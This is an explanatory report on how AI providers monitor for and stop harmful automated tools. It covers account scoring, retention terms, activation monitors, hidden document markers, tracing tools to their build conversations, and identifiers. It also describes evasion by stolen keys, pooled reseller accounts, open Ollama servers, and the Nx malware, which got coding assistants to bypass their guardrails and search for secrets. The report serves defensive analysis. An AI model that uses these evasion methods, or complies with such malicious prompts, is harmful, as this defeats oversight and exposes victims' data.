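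Microsoft gives the most detailed account of the last stage, for the OpenAI models it sells through its cloud service, Azure. Its system scores each customer's pattern of use. The score rises if the classifiers flag harmful content often, if the content is severe, or if the behaviour looks deliberate, for example because someone repeatedly tries to get round the safeguards. A language model may then review a sample of the suspicious prompts and replies. If the result of that review is too uncertain, an employee may read them.

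The company hosting the model sees all this, and it may not be the company that developed the model. Microsoft says that prompts sent to these models on Azure are not available to OpenAI. But Google Cloud says that customers who want to use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on its platform must agree to share their prompts and the models' replies with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

### How long the text lasts

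The table compares the standard terms in OpenAI's data guide, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and the Google and Microsoft documentation.

| Service | What it keeps for abuse monitoring | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts and replies, up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to protect people from harm |
| Anthropic API | Prompts and replies, up to 30 days | Up to 2 years for flagged text and 7 years for the classifiers' scores |
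| Gemini API | Prompts and replies, 55 days | None given |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts from suspicious activity only, up to 90 days | By default, none from customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement |
| Azure | A sample of suspicious prompts and replies, no period given | None from customers approved for modified monitoring |

Simon (2025) pointed out in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, that a statement about 30-day storage had disappeared from Azure OpenAI's privacy page since the previous September.

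At 200 calls a night, a 30-day log would hold 6,000 of the shop tool's calls, and a 55-day log would hold 11,000. Either is plenty for finding a pattern. The time limit matters more when the first warning comes from outside the provider. If a researcher reports a tool that has been running for a year, the provider may have only the last month or two of text, plus whatever its classifiers had already flagged.

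Some customers have a *zero data retention* (ZDR) contract, under which the provider does not store their prompts and replies after processing them. OpenAI offers this only to customers it approves, who become responsible for making sure their own users follow its policies. ZDR doesn't cover features that depend on stored data, such as saved conversations and uploaded files. OpenAI still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, which US law requires it to report. After written notice, it can also withdraw ZDR for particular models if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store and read whatever its classifiers flag.

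The filters still run under a ZDR contract. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing checks for these customers judge each interaction individually, a form of per-turn moderation. OpenAI also collects account and usage data that contain no customer text, so it could still notice that an account sends 200 requests at 2 a.m. every day, but it could not read them later.

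### Signs of an unattended tool

A program's calls look different from a person's. Most of the text in each call is the same because it comes from a template. The calls may arrive at the same minute every night, or follow one another faster than anyone could type. The template also often specifies a fixed format for the reply, so that the program can use it directly. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the PROMPTFLUX malware prompted Gemini to return only code, and one variant was meant to call the model every hour.

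Software can recognise a template without anyone reading the prompts. Google Cloud may turn text logged for its most sensitive cybersecurity model into "anonymized shingles". Shingles are usually short, overlapping pieces of text, and two prompts made from the same template share many of them. Google does not say whether it uses them to recognise templates.

Network addresses can also help reveal a harmful tool. If malware contains one API key and infects 500 computers, the provider will see that key in use from 500 unrelated homes and offices. But a phone app would produce the same pattern if its developer had carelessly stored a key inside it. NIK C2 can avoid the pattern by using each victim's own key from that victim's computer.

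These signs help a provider find programs that run without supervision, but they aren't evidence of harm. The original review summariser also had a constant template and ran at two in the morning. The provider needs some other reason to suspect a program, such as filter flags that add up over thousands of calls.

A sudden change in an account's traffic may be a better clue. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares a batch of recent queries with a sample of trusted traffic and measures how much the two sets differ overall. It tests this on attempts to copy a model by sending it many queries, each of which can look harmless. Across 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic, the best method detected most attacks with almost no false alarms, even when the batch also contained other users' queries.

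That result may not carry over to harmful tools, because an honest program with an unusual job would also stand out from ordinary traffic. But a provider could compare an account's requests with its earlier ones. The shop's account requested polite summaries for weeks, then one night began requesting abuse. Comparing the requests from before and after that night would show the change even if the filters missed the wording.

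### Summaries of many conversations

Nobody can read millions of conversations, and most customers would object if someone tried. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) was an early attempt to learn what people use a model for without reading their chats. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from such systems, describes four stages:

1. A model extracts the main features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out personal details.
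2. Software converts the descriptions into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, then groups conversations whose numbers are close. It removes groups with too few conversations or users.
3. Another model writes a summary of each group.
4. A further model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5 and looks for names, places and other details that could identify someone.

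Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to requests for help with a dark comedy. This helps analysts find kinds of misuse that nobody had thought to look for. If 300 accounts start asking for flirtatious messages from invented golf enthusiasts, the group may appear in the hierarchy before anyone has written a rule against it.

The method is worse at finding a single tool. The shop's program could fill a large group with near-identical conversations, but they would all come from one user, and a rule that removes groups with too few users would hide them. To act on a group that does appear, an investigator would also need to know which accounts it came from, which is the kind of information the privacy measures are meant to remove. Those measures are imperfect, so *CLIOPATRA* and *CanaryBench* (2026) both test group summaries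 for leaks.

A second approach summarises each account's activity. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic does this for Claude's ability to operate a computer. A model summarises individual interactions, then summarises those summaries. In the paper's example, a single request to click a button on a website looks the same whether it comes from someone testing the site or from a fraud that charges advertisers for fake clicks. For the shop's tool, the first level might record one hostile message about a frying pan, while the second would record 200 hostile messages every night for a month.

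Sumers and colleagues presented the technique as early research. It needs stored text, or at least stored summaries, and someone has to pay for a model to read everything.

Monitors that read the model's internal activity can need much less computation. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing each token. They trained it on more than a million labelled pieces of agents' work. In tests it caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that read the text. The researchers set the detection threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. With 64 simultaneous users and an extra graphics processor for the classifier, output slowed by 0.6%.

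### Why most alerts can be wrong

If harmful accounts are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most alerts wrong. The following figures are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detector flags 90% of the malicious accounts and 0.1% of the honest ones. The provider then sends every flagged account to a second, independent review, which confirms 90% of the malicious accounts it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the honest ones.

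| | Malicious accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the detector | 900 | 9,999 | About 8% |
| After the second review | 810 | About 100 | About 89% |

If the provider banned every account the detector flagged, it would ban 11 honest customers for each malicious one. The second review prevents nearly all of these mistaken bans, but it also lowers the share of malicious accounts the provider catches from 90% to 81%, so 190 malicious accounts remain active.

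This improvement requires the second review to be independent of the detector. If the second reviewer reads the same prompts and finds the same things suspicious, it will repeat many of the detector's mistakes. If it wrongly confirmed 20% of the flagged honest accounts instead of 1%, about 2,000 of them would remain flagged, and only 29% of the final flags would be right. A review is more independent if it uses other evidence, such as payment records or the customer's own explanation. Microsoft warns that its detection may be less accurate for customers who have opted out of human review.

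At the rates Alfano and colleagues report, the first stage would raise many more false alarms. It would catch 931 of the 1,000 malicious accounts but also flag 5% of the rest, or about 500,000 accounts, so only about one flag in 540 would be correct. This comparison is rough because their rates are for pieces of work and sessions, not accounts. Such a monitor would still be useful for choosing which sessions get a slower check, or for pausing a reply for a few seconds.

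### Hidden markers in documents

Most of these methods try to judge whether a request is harmful. In March 2026, a team that included some of PromptLock's creators proposed a way to avoid that judgement when malware sends stolen files to a model. Organisations would hide markers in some of their documents, and providers would check incoming text for them (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026, *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*).

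An organisation uses a secret key to compute a code for each marked file. It can then hide the code in two ways. In an existing document, software swaps or adds characters that readers won't notice, such as slightly different spaces, invisible characters, or letters from another alphabet that look the same. Alternatively, a small language model writes a realistic decoy document whose choice of words carries the code, and software also adds some of the hidden characters.

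The provider runs a filter on each prompt before it reaches the model. The filter extracts any hidden code and checks whether it belongs to a registered organisation, without having to interpret the document. If the code is registered, the provider can block the request and raise an alarm. Even with 10 million registered codes, a random code has about a 3 in 10^32 chance of matching one of them. In another version of the scheme, the provider stores only a 32-byte public key for each organisation and needs no list of files.

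Raz and colleagues tested whether the codes survive changes to the text:

| Change to the text | Marked existing documents | Decoy documents |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, pasting and reformatting | 100% recovered | 100% recovered |
| Standard clean-up by websites and other software | 100% recovered | 100% recovered |
| Deliberate removal of hidden characters | Not reliably recovered | 97% recovered |
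| Complete rewording by a language model | Defeats every method | Defeats every method |

One combination of markers reduced recovery from 97% to zero because one kind of marker damaged another. The team also tested the system against ransomware modelled on PromptLock. With both kinds of document, the filter detected and blocked the marked files while the malware was still examining the victim's data, before it had encrypted anything.

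The scheme works only on malware that sends documents to a model. It could also catch QUIETVAULT if the AI tools QUIETVAULT uses on the victim's computer sent a marked file to a participating provider. But LAMEHUG asked its model only for commands and sent the stolen documents straight to the attackers, so the provider would not have seen a marker. The scheme also can't help if the model runs locally. Providers would have to agree to run the filter, and Raz and colleagues leave open how organisations would register their keys and how providers would notify them.

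An employee might have set off the alarm by pasting the file into a chatbot to get a summary, so an alarm would not prove theft. Raz and colleagues count detecting such uploads as a second use, because many organisations want to know about them too. But a provider that banned accounts automatically would punish careless employees along with thieves.

### Stopping the tool

Once a provider suspects an account, it can respond in several ways, from blocking a single call to banning the customer.

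| Response | Effect on a harmful tool | Effect on honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Block the call | Stops one message, but the tool can send the next | A mistake costs them one reply |
| Slow the replies or limit the number of calls | Reduces the harm per hour | Their apps become slow or unreliable for a while |
| Ask for identity or an explanation | Puts off some deployers, while others lie or leave | Takes time, and may exclude people without documents or a registered business |
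| Revoke the key | Stops every copy of the tool that relies on it | Breaks the owner's software until they install a new key |
| Ban the account | Stops all of its keys until the deployer opens another account | Can cut off a whole company and its customers |

OpenAI may first hold back a reply while it runs more checks, and the user may notice only a delay. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it ends the organisation's access to GPT-5. Google starts with an email, then may limit or suspend access, and closes accounts only for serious violations. It provides a link for appeals. Microsoft usually gives customers a chance to explain or fix the problem, except in severe or repeated cases.

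Warnings protect honest developers, who may need a few days to find the user responsible, but they also give a malicious deployer more time to use the tool. If OpenAI gave the shop owner seven days, her tool could make another 1,400 calls and email each reply to every customer on her list. Blocking the calls during that week would prevent most of this.

End-user identifiers let a provider block one person without affecting everyone else. OpenAI can block an identifier completely, but it says it currently cannot unblock one, so a mistake is hard to correct. OpenRouter, the intermediary that VOLTA uses, warns that if a customer's requests include no identifier, they all share one identity, so a block caused by one user can affect the customer's whole account. Microsoft shows the developer an abuse score between 0 and 1 for each end user and suggests slowing or suspending those who turn out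 to be abusive, but this doesn't help if the developer is causing the harm.

Revoking a key is especially effective against malware that uses the same key in every copy, because all the copies lose access within seconds. If the attacker stole the key, revoking it also ends the owner's losses, but it stops the owner's legitimate software from working too. If the key belongs to the attacker's own account, the attacker can create a new one in a minute, though they still have to get it to the infected computers. The provider therefore has to close the account as well.

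### Monitoring and confidentiality

To find patterns across many calls, a provider has to store the calls or have someone else store them. Many customers send material they have promised not to share, such as medical records, legal advice or unpublished accounts.

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage for its most capable models, even for customers with zero-data-retention contracts. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that monitoring requires this storage because some attacks only become visible across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored text by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in cases such as an automated flag. The system records each access, and the reviewers cannot alter the record.

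Many businesses still objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that they generally accepted the security argument but found the policy hard to follow. They would have had to change contracts and tell their own customers that another company was storing their data. Some also work under rules that restrict who may read certain documents. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed the policy after these objections.

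Anthropic's new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Automated monitors check a moving window of recent traffic for serious misuse, including signs of stolen keys, and alert the customer's staff. According to *Covered Models*, as of November 2026 Anthropic still offered eligible customers temporary ZDR for their internal applications while it introduced the system. OpenAI had announced a similar design, Private Safety Processing, in August. Under that design, the customer holds the text or its decryption key, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Neither change affects people on ordinary consumer plans, who never had ZDR.

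These systems suit cases in which the customer is honest and someone else, such as an employee or a thief with a stolen key, is misusing its account. They offer less protection if the customer is running the harmful tool, because the customer would receive the alerts about its own behaviour. OpenAI's version reduces this problem because OpenAI also gets a signal, which it can use to decide whether to act. The weakness may matter little in practice, since the customers who asked for these arrangements are mostly banks, hospitals and large companies that the provider has already vetted. A scammer with a new account and a prepaid card is unlikely to get such an arrangement, so the provider would still have the usual log.

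For ordinary accounts, storing text for a month with mostly automated review seems reasonable, because it lets the provider find tools whose individual calls look harmless. But most of the customers affected are honest. In the example above, the detector sent the text of about 10,000 honest accounts to a second review to find 900 malicious ones. How much confidentiality honest customers lose depends on whether software or a person does the reviewing, and on how quickly the provider deletes the text afterwards. Anthropic describes the kinds of attack that require stored data to detect but does not say how many it has caught that way, so customers cannot yet compare the benefit with the confidentiality they lose.

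## Can a running tool be traced to the conversation that built it?

When a provider closes the account behind a harmful tool, its builder can still make another. To prevent that, someone has to link the calls the tool makes while running to the conversation in which it was built. This is easiest when one company holds both records and also hosts the app. It is harder when the tool runs elsewhere, and hardest when the model that built the tool and the model it calls belong to different companies.

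### When one company hosts the app

Several companies will write an app from a description, host it and let it call a model. Their documentation shows what could be used to trace an app back to its builder.

| Hosted app | Who pays for the model calls | What identifies the app | Link to the build conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude artifact made in a chat before 16 September 2026 | Each user, through their own Claude plan | Its web link and the maker's account | The app stays tied to its chat |
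| Google AI Studio app | The maker, whose key handles every user's calls | A hosting service and, in most cases, the maker's cloud project | The coding agent keeps the context of earlier prompts |
| ChatGPT Site | The maker, in one published example | Its web address and the owner's account | The owner can edit the Site from the chat that created it |
| Lovable app | The maker's workspace | An API key unique to the project | The maker requests changes in the project's chat |

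Anthropic could probably trace a suspicious app to the conversation that built it quickly. Anthropic's *Share artifacts* explains that a company on an Enterprise plan can take down a former employee's older app by deleting the chat it was made in. OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites* likewise tells owners to open the original chat to change a Site. The app's model calls may still involve a second account. A vendor's guide, go9x's *What is ChatGPT Sites and How to Use It*, describes a Site that read receipts and needed the maker's own OpenAI API key.

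Comparing the build conversation with the runtime calls could expose a false description of the tool. A maker might ask for a role-play app, while the runtime calls show that its users believe they are talking to real people. The company could also see many later changes to the tool. If the kitchenware shop's owner had used a hosted app and rewritten her template in its chat panel, her request for abusive messages would have been in the build conversation. She could have avoided this by having the app read its template from a database she edited herself.

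Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not disclose in these products' documentation whether they make such comparisons. Google automatically reviews AI Studio apps but does not specify whether the review includes the build conversation or the runtime calls. OpenAI's *Understanding responsibilities for your ChatGPT Sites* says only that OpenAI "may use" abuse detection on public Sites. OpenAI can remove a Site without tracing it, because its *ChatGPT Sites Terms* allow removal at any time for any reason. Lovable holds both the project chat and the record of calls, but says it keeps the text of calls for debugging and improving the app.

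Hosted material can at least be traced to an account or taken down, as two incidents show. The security company Trend Micro reported malicious shared Claude chats to Anthropic, which disabled them and banned the accounts responsible. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* describes a fake download page for Claude's desktop app, published as a Claude artifact, that was gone by 22 July 2026 after Huntress reported it. Outsiders alerted Anthropic in both cases, and neither report describes a tool that called a model.

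A tool may also be traced to the wrong conversation. Anyone can copy the code of an older published Claude app into a new chat and ask for changes. The new app then leads to the new chat, which contains the pasted code but not the requests that produced it. Google similarly lets people copy apps from its gallery. A web address may also lead to a different app than it once did, because Google lets others claim an app's custom address after its owner deletes or unpublishes the app.

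Anthropic has restricted who can use new artifacts that call Claude. In artifacts made since 16 September, the features that call Claude don't work for people outside the maker's organisation who have only the link. On personal plans, that means everyone except the maker, so a scammer couldn't use a new artifact to have Claude chat with strangers. Older artifacts still work for anyone who signs in.

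Tools hosted on Lovable and Replit usually call the model provider with the host's credentials, and the host knows which project made the calls. Replit also lets makers use their own API keys. When they do, the provider bills them directly and can identify the account itself.

### When the tool runs somewhere else

Suppose the shop owner had built her program in a chat with Claude, then run it on her own server with an Anthropic API key. No hosted app would link the chat to the program's API calls, but Anthropic could compare account details, such as an email address or a payment card. If she had used different details for each account, Anthropic would have to compare the text of the chat with the text of the calls.

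The prompt template is the most useful text to compare, because it may appear in the build conversation and then in every call the tool makes. A 60-word template contains 56 overlapping five-word sequences. If the owner replaced ten consecutive words in the middle, 14 of those sequences would change and the other 42, or 75%, would still match.

Her harassment template was new, so it might share almost nothing with the build conversation. But the same account had been sending the original template for weeks, and the provider could match those earlier calls to the conversation if it still had them. A match would be weak evidence if the template came from a popular tutorial, since thousands of honest developers might use the same words.

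In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) suggest a related method, in which a company looks for similarities between one user's inputs in different sessions. They consider it invasive and perhaps suitable only when the stakes are high. The company must also know that the sessions belong to the same user.

In at least one case, the "Date Bait" scam, OpenAI linked ChatGPT accounts to an API customer and banned both, though it did not explain how it linked them.

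### When the models belong to different companies

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that the malicious actors it disrupted were "increasingly" using several AI models. In February 2026, it added that these actors may use different models at different points in their work. OpenAI gave no count either time, and using several models doesn't necessarily mean that one built a tool and another ran inside it.

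One of OpenAI's examples is "Stop News", a Russian propaganda operation. Its operators split video scripts into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a video prompt for each, apparently for another company's model. OpenAI found a video on TikTok whose images matched the prompts, but it could not confirm which service had made it. The operators did this work by hand, but an automated tool would be hard to trace for the same reason. The provider of the model that built the tool may have the instructions, and the public may see the output, but neither can identify the company that has records of the calls the tool made when it ran.

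Three remedies could help, but they depend on different people's cooperation.

| Remedy | One company hosts the app | Same company, tool runs elsewhere | Different companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers for AI systems | The host can attach them itself | The tool has to carry the builder's identifier | The tool has to carry it, and both companies have to recognise it |
| Build records | The host may already have them | The provider can search its own records | The runtime provider or an investigator has to supply something to search for |
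| Shared signals | Useful mainly for finding related accounts elsewhere | Useful mainly for finding related accounts elsewhere | Can work without the deployer's cooperation |

### Identifiers for AI systems

Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose giving an identifier to each *instance* of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session. The identifier would come with information such as the instance's past incidents and links to any instances that created it or that it created.

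In the researchers' example, an AI agent starts several others, possibly through different companies, and has them make scam phone calls. The telephone service records each caller's identifier. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. The researchers concede that the police might find the same person through network addresses, so in this case the identifiers might only save time.

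A tool built by a model breaks this chain. When the tool later calls a model, it starts a new instance with no recorded connection to the one that built it. To preserve the connection, the builder model would have to write its identifier into the tool, and the tool would have to send it with every call. A deployer could delete the identifier or replace it with somebody else's. A digital signature can show who issued an identifier, but not that the tool carrying it is the one the model built. Chan, Kolt and colleagues warn that innocent users could be falsely accused, and that identifiers should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

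Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, also discuss *identity binding*, which links an agent to a person or company. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only when necessary. But the researchers point out that ordinary software has no such identifiers and that agents can write software that interacts with other services. If an email service required identifiers from AI agents, the shop's program could present itself as an ordinary mailing program, which in most respects it would be.

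Another problem is that some agents may not get identifiers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that commercial platforms can issue identifiers to their own agents but have no incentive to issue them to agents they don't control. People who run their own agents have no comparable issuer. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no technical standard covers the whole process by which people and agents delegate work to other agents.

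Identifiers therefore seem most useful where a host can attach them or another service can require them. Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend limited trials of identifiers, especially where AI systems move money or contact people. They would still let systems without identifiers use such services, perhaps with lower limits.

### Records of how the software was built

A build record shows which model wrote or changed a piece of software, when, and in which session. Some development tools already create parts of one. For example, AI Studio can send each change to GitHub with a message written by the model. These records help honest teams track their code, but anyone who wants to hide the code's origin can copy the files into a new project without the history.

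A deployer can't delete records kept by the builder model's provider. The provider could compute a short value, called a fingerprint, from the code its model writes, then store it and check it against malware that investigators find. However, an exact fingerprint no longer matches if the code is compiled or even slightly edited. The prompt template may survive these changes better, because the program has to send it to the runtime model in readable form. Researchers found MalTerminal by searching malware for stored prompts, and a provider could search its build conversations for prompts found in a malicious tool. This could work even if another company served the runtime model, as long as the deployer had kept the template and the builder model's provider had kept the conversation.

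OpenAI has compared its records with malware that outsiders found, though not with malware known to call a model. Chinese-language accounts had used ChatGPT to work on code that partly matched GOVERSHELL, malware described by the security company Volexity. The email address behind at least one account had also reportedly sent phishing messages, and an address like that can connect an account to an attack even when the malware's origin can't be determined from its code. In another case, Korean-language accounts behaved much like the attackers in a report by the security company Trellix, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models had generated the malware from that campaign.

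### Sharing signals between companies

Companies already exchange some of this information. OpenAI gave "relevant indicators" to partners after each of the three hacking cases in its October 2025 report. The report doesn't list them, but in security work the term usually covers details such as email addresses, web domains and file fingerprints. OpenAI and Meta also shared information about scammers, which contributed to further investigations and enforcement. Anthropic also alerted other companies about the dating apps.

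Companies also share information through published reports, though this is slower. One report from Anthropic helped OpenAI recognise a returning influence operator. None of these accounts describes a company using another company's signal to find the conversation in which a model built a tool.

To help trace a harmful tool to the conversation that built it, the company that caught the tool could send other providers fingerprints of short sequences from the tool's template. Those providers could look for matches in conversations where their own models built tools, without receiving any of the deployer's data or sending back any of their customers' text. If the deployer had rewritten the template, account details such as an email address might still match.

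### Privacy, missing labels and commercial secrecy

All these remedies would also affect ordinary developers. Chan, Wei and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers. A database that links tools to their builders could also leak, or a government could demand access to it.

A provider could limit the intrusion by looking for a build conversation only after other evidence showed that a tool was harmful. In the earlier example with 10 million accounts, its staff might then read the build conversations of only about 100 honest developers. However, the provider would still have to run software over many other people's conversations to search for a template. A correct match could also lead to someone who wrote a harmless program that another person later misused.

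Malicious users can remove labels, as Chan, Wei and colleagues acknowledge. Labels might still catch careless operators, such as the one who named his program "fake_news_3.py". But providers could hardly treat a missing label as suspicious, because most legitimate software doesn't have one.

Commercial secrecy is another obstacle, because a company may not want competitors to learn who its customers are or how it detects abuse. Sharing fingerprints instead of conversations would reveal less, and companies could agree to exchange fingerprints only in confirmed cases of serious harm.

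Companies also have a security reason to keep some signals private. OpenAI found scammers asking ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, possibly because people online had been discussing them as a sign of AI writing. But private sharing makes mistakes harder to correct. If several companies banned a customer because of one company's mistaken signal, the customer might never learn where the accusation came from. A company that receives a signal should therefore investigate the account, and ban it only if the company's own records support the suspicion.

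## What if the calls use stolen keys, resellers or a local model?

Tracing a harmful tool or shutting it down usually starts with the account that pays for its model calls. A deployer can avoid this by using a stolen key to someone else's account, buying access through a reseller, or running a model locally, which needs no account. Each method hides different information from the provider, but often someone else can still act, such as the key's owner.

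### Stolen keys

When a tool runs on a stolen key, the provider still receives every call, but the account's name and payment details belong to the victim, so banning the account would punish the victim instead of the attacker.

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, its incident-response business. The victims were financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and Asia Pacific (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*). In some cases the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day. Google says the total reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*). When the security company Sysdig coined the word "LLMjacking" in May 2024, it put the worst case at $46,000 a day (Clark, 2026, *LLMjacking evolved*).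 Mandiant mostly sees incidents serious enough to need outside help, so typical losses are probably smaller.

Some of the attackers found working credentials that developers had left in public GitHub repositories by mistake. Others took over login sessions or exploited flaws in *gateways*, programs that connect a company to several model providers. A gateway is a valuable target because it may hold keys for all of those providers. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for planting malicious code in several software projects, including the popular gateway LiteLLM. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that this could expose many companies' AI keys. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, by Microsoft researchers Gund and Maniath (2026), also describes attacks on LiteLLM gateways in which the attackers collected credentials.

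An attacker who gets into a company's cloud account can do more than one who has a single key. In several of Mandiant's cases, the attackers switched on model services that the company had never used. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes one group that tried to create more API keys inside its victims' accounts, and another that kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts for its programs to get round usage limits. Revoking the first stolen key may achieve little until the owner finds the others. It may also achieve little against malware such as PROMPTSPY, whose operators can send it a new key.

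At least one attacker used this kind of access to run a tool that calls a model. According to TechRadar, the attacker installed a backdoor (a program that lets an attacker keep getting into a system) that queried a language model to work through instructions and then ran commands on the machine.

The company that owns the key knows better than the provider what its own software is supposed to do. Google advises companies to set spending caps, limit each key to particular models and amounts of use, and treat any unauthorised activation of a model service as a critical incident. That last measure could have exposed the attackers who switched on unused services.

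Caps and bills are more likely to reveal large-scale theft than to reveal a single harmful tool. In one case, attackers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. At 200 calls a night, the kitchenware shop's harassment tool would need almost seven years to make that many. If the tool ran on a key stolen from a company that already makes thousands of calls a day, the company might never notice the extra cost.

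### Resellers and pooled accounts

A reseller hides its customers' identities from the provider. If it also spreads each customer's calls over many accounts, the provider can't easily tell which calls came from the same customer.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report describes a growing set of tools for obtaining and pooling accounts with model providers. Some combine many accounts, often from several providers, behind one connection. Others register new accounts automatically, getting past the checks meant to keep bots out, and exploit free trials. One hacking group linked to China tried to use a program that opens premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Another, which has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. If a provider bans one account in a pool, the rest can keep working.

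Some resellers fill their pools with stolen keys. Google calls these services "LLM Mixers" and says that some criminals now specialise in breaking in while others sell the access. In one incident, a service left a victim with almost $1 million in model costs while charging its own customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models. At that price, the cost of model calls is hardly an obstacle for someone deploying a harmful tool.

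Pooling also weakens account-level monitoring because it mixes one customer's calls with everyone else's. In an earlier example, a check flagged 0.1% of a harmful tool's 20,000 messages, compared with 0.01% of an ordinary program's. A reseller might divide the tool's messages evenly among 20 accounts that each also carry 19,000 ordinary messages.

| What the provider examines | Expected flags | Expected flags if all the traffic were ordinary |
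|---|---|---|
| One account in the pool | 2.9 | 2 |
| All 20 accounts together | 58 | 40 |
| The tool's 20,000 messages alone | 20 | 2 |

If ten flags trigger a review, each account has only about a 1 in 1,200 chance of being reviewed. Linking the accounts helps, but the total number of flags still doesn't show which customer is responsible. The tool stands out clearly only when the provider also separates the tool's messages from the others, for instance by grouping messages that share a template.

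Google recommends that providers look for the pools by analysing data about the network infrastructure that API aggregators use. For example, if 50 accounts in different names send their requests through the same few servers, one operator probably controls the accounts. This evidence identifies a reseller, but not necessarily a harmful one, because legitimate services such as OpenRouter also send many customers' requests through their own systems.

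A legitimate reseller can block the customer responsible if the provider tells it which calls were harmful, but a criminal one has no reason to cooperate. TechRadar reports that the criminal gateways meter their customers' usage, so they must be able to tell them apart. Investigators who seized a gateway might therefore learn more about the deployer from its records than from the provider's logs.

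### The victim's own AI tools

An attacker may not need a key if the victim's computer already has an AI assistant logged in. In August 2025, attackers exploited this through Nx, a software build tool with millions of weekly downloads.

On 26 August, they published malicious versions of Nx on npm, a site where programmers share JavaScript code. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity*, installing one of these versions ran a script that collected cryptocurrency wallets, GitHub tokens and other secrets. The script also looked for command-line assistants from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI coding agents for malware in the Nx malicious package* explains that the script had these assistants search the computer for sensitive files, using settings that bypassed their guardrails. The script then posted the stolen data in public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts.

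GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, found as many as 1,346 of these repositories. This is a rough guide to the number of victims, because one person could have several and some might have disappeared before the count. The attackers also used stolen tokens to make private repositories public. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that one organisation had over 700 repositories leaked. In a third phase, beginning on 31 August, the attackers used two compromised accounts to publish more than 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation.

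The evidence on refusals is weaker. *s1ngularity*, a personal blog post by kfchou, reports that some assistants refused the harmful prompts but many carried them out, and it gives no rate. A refusal would not have prevented the theft, because the script also collected secrets without the assistants' help.

The calls reached the model providers from real customers, on their usual computers, through the providers' own software, so there was no attacker's account to ban or key to revoke. But the providers did receive the prompts, and a sudden run of similar requests to search for secrets, from many unrelated accounts, is the kind of pattern that Brown and colleagues' 2026 monitor looks for. A provider that recognised the pattern could have blocked the prompt for everyone without closing any accounts.

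Other organisations could stop parts of the attack that the model providers had no control over. The malicious versions were removed from npm, GitHub intervened on the morning of 27 August and later removed leaked repositories, and the Nx team left warnings for victims in the repositories that the malware had created. The victims' employers were often in a worse position because, as Wiz points out, much of the evidence was in individual users' repositories, outside the employers' own logs.

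The stolen secrets included keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google AI and OpenRouter, so an attack that used its victims' assistants could supply keys for other tools.

### Model servers left open to the internet

Many organisations run open-weight models on their own servers. Ollama, the program that the "Peer Review" surveillance tool was set to use, doesn't require a password by default. If the owner connects an Ollama server to the internet without adding a password, anyone who finds it can use the model. Clark cites independent researchers who counted about 175,000 openly reachable Ollama servers in more than 130 countries. The count doesn't show how many run a model capable enough to be useful, and some may be decoys set up by security researchers.

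A tool that uses one of these servers needs no account or key, and the deployer gets no bill. The server's owner could read every call, because the calls arrive on the owner's machine. But an owner who left the server open by accident is probably not checking what strangers send to it. Clark says such an owner would notice a heavier computing load and an open port (a point where the server accepts connections), but would not recognise an attack in progress.

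In June 2026, Sysdig watched someone use an open Ollama server to run an automated hacking tool for about 15 hours over two days. The tool sent its full instructions with every request, so Sysdig could work out each of its stages and see the developer adding new ones. Every target was on a private network, apparently for practice. Clark says the tool may have had a legitimate purpose, although using the server without permission was still illegal.

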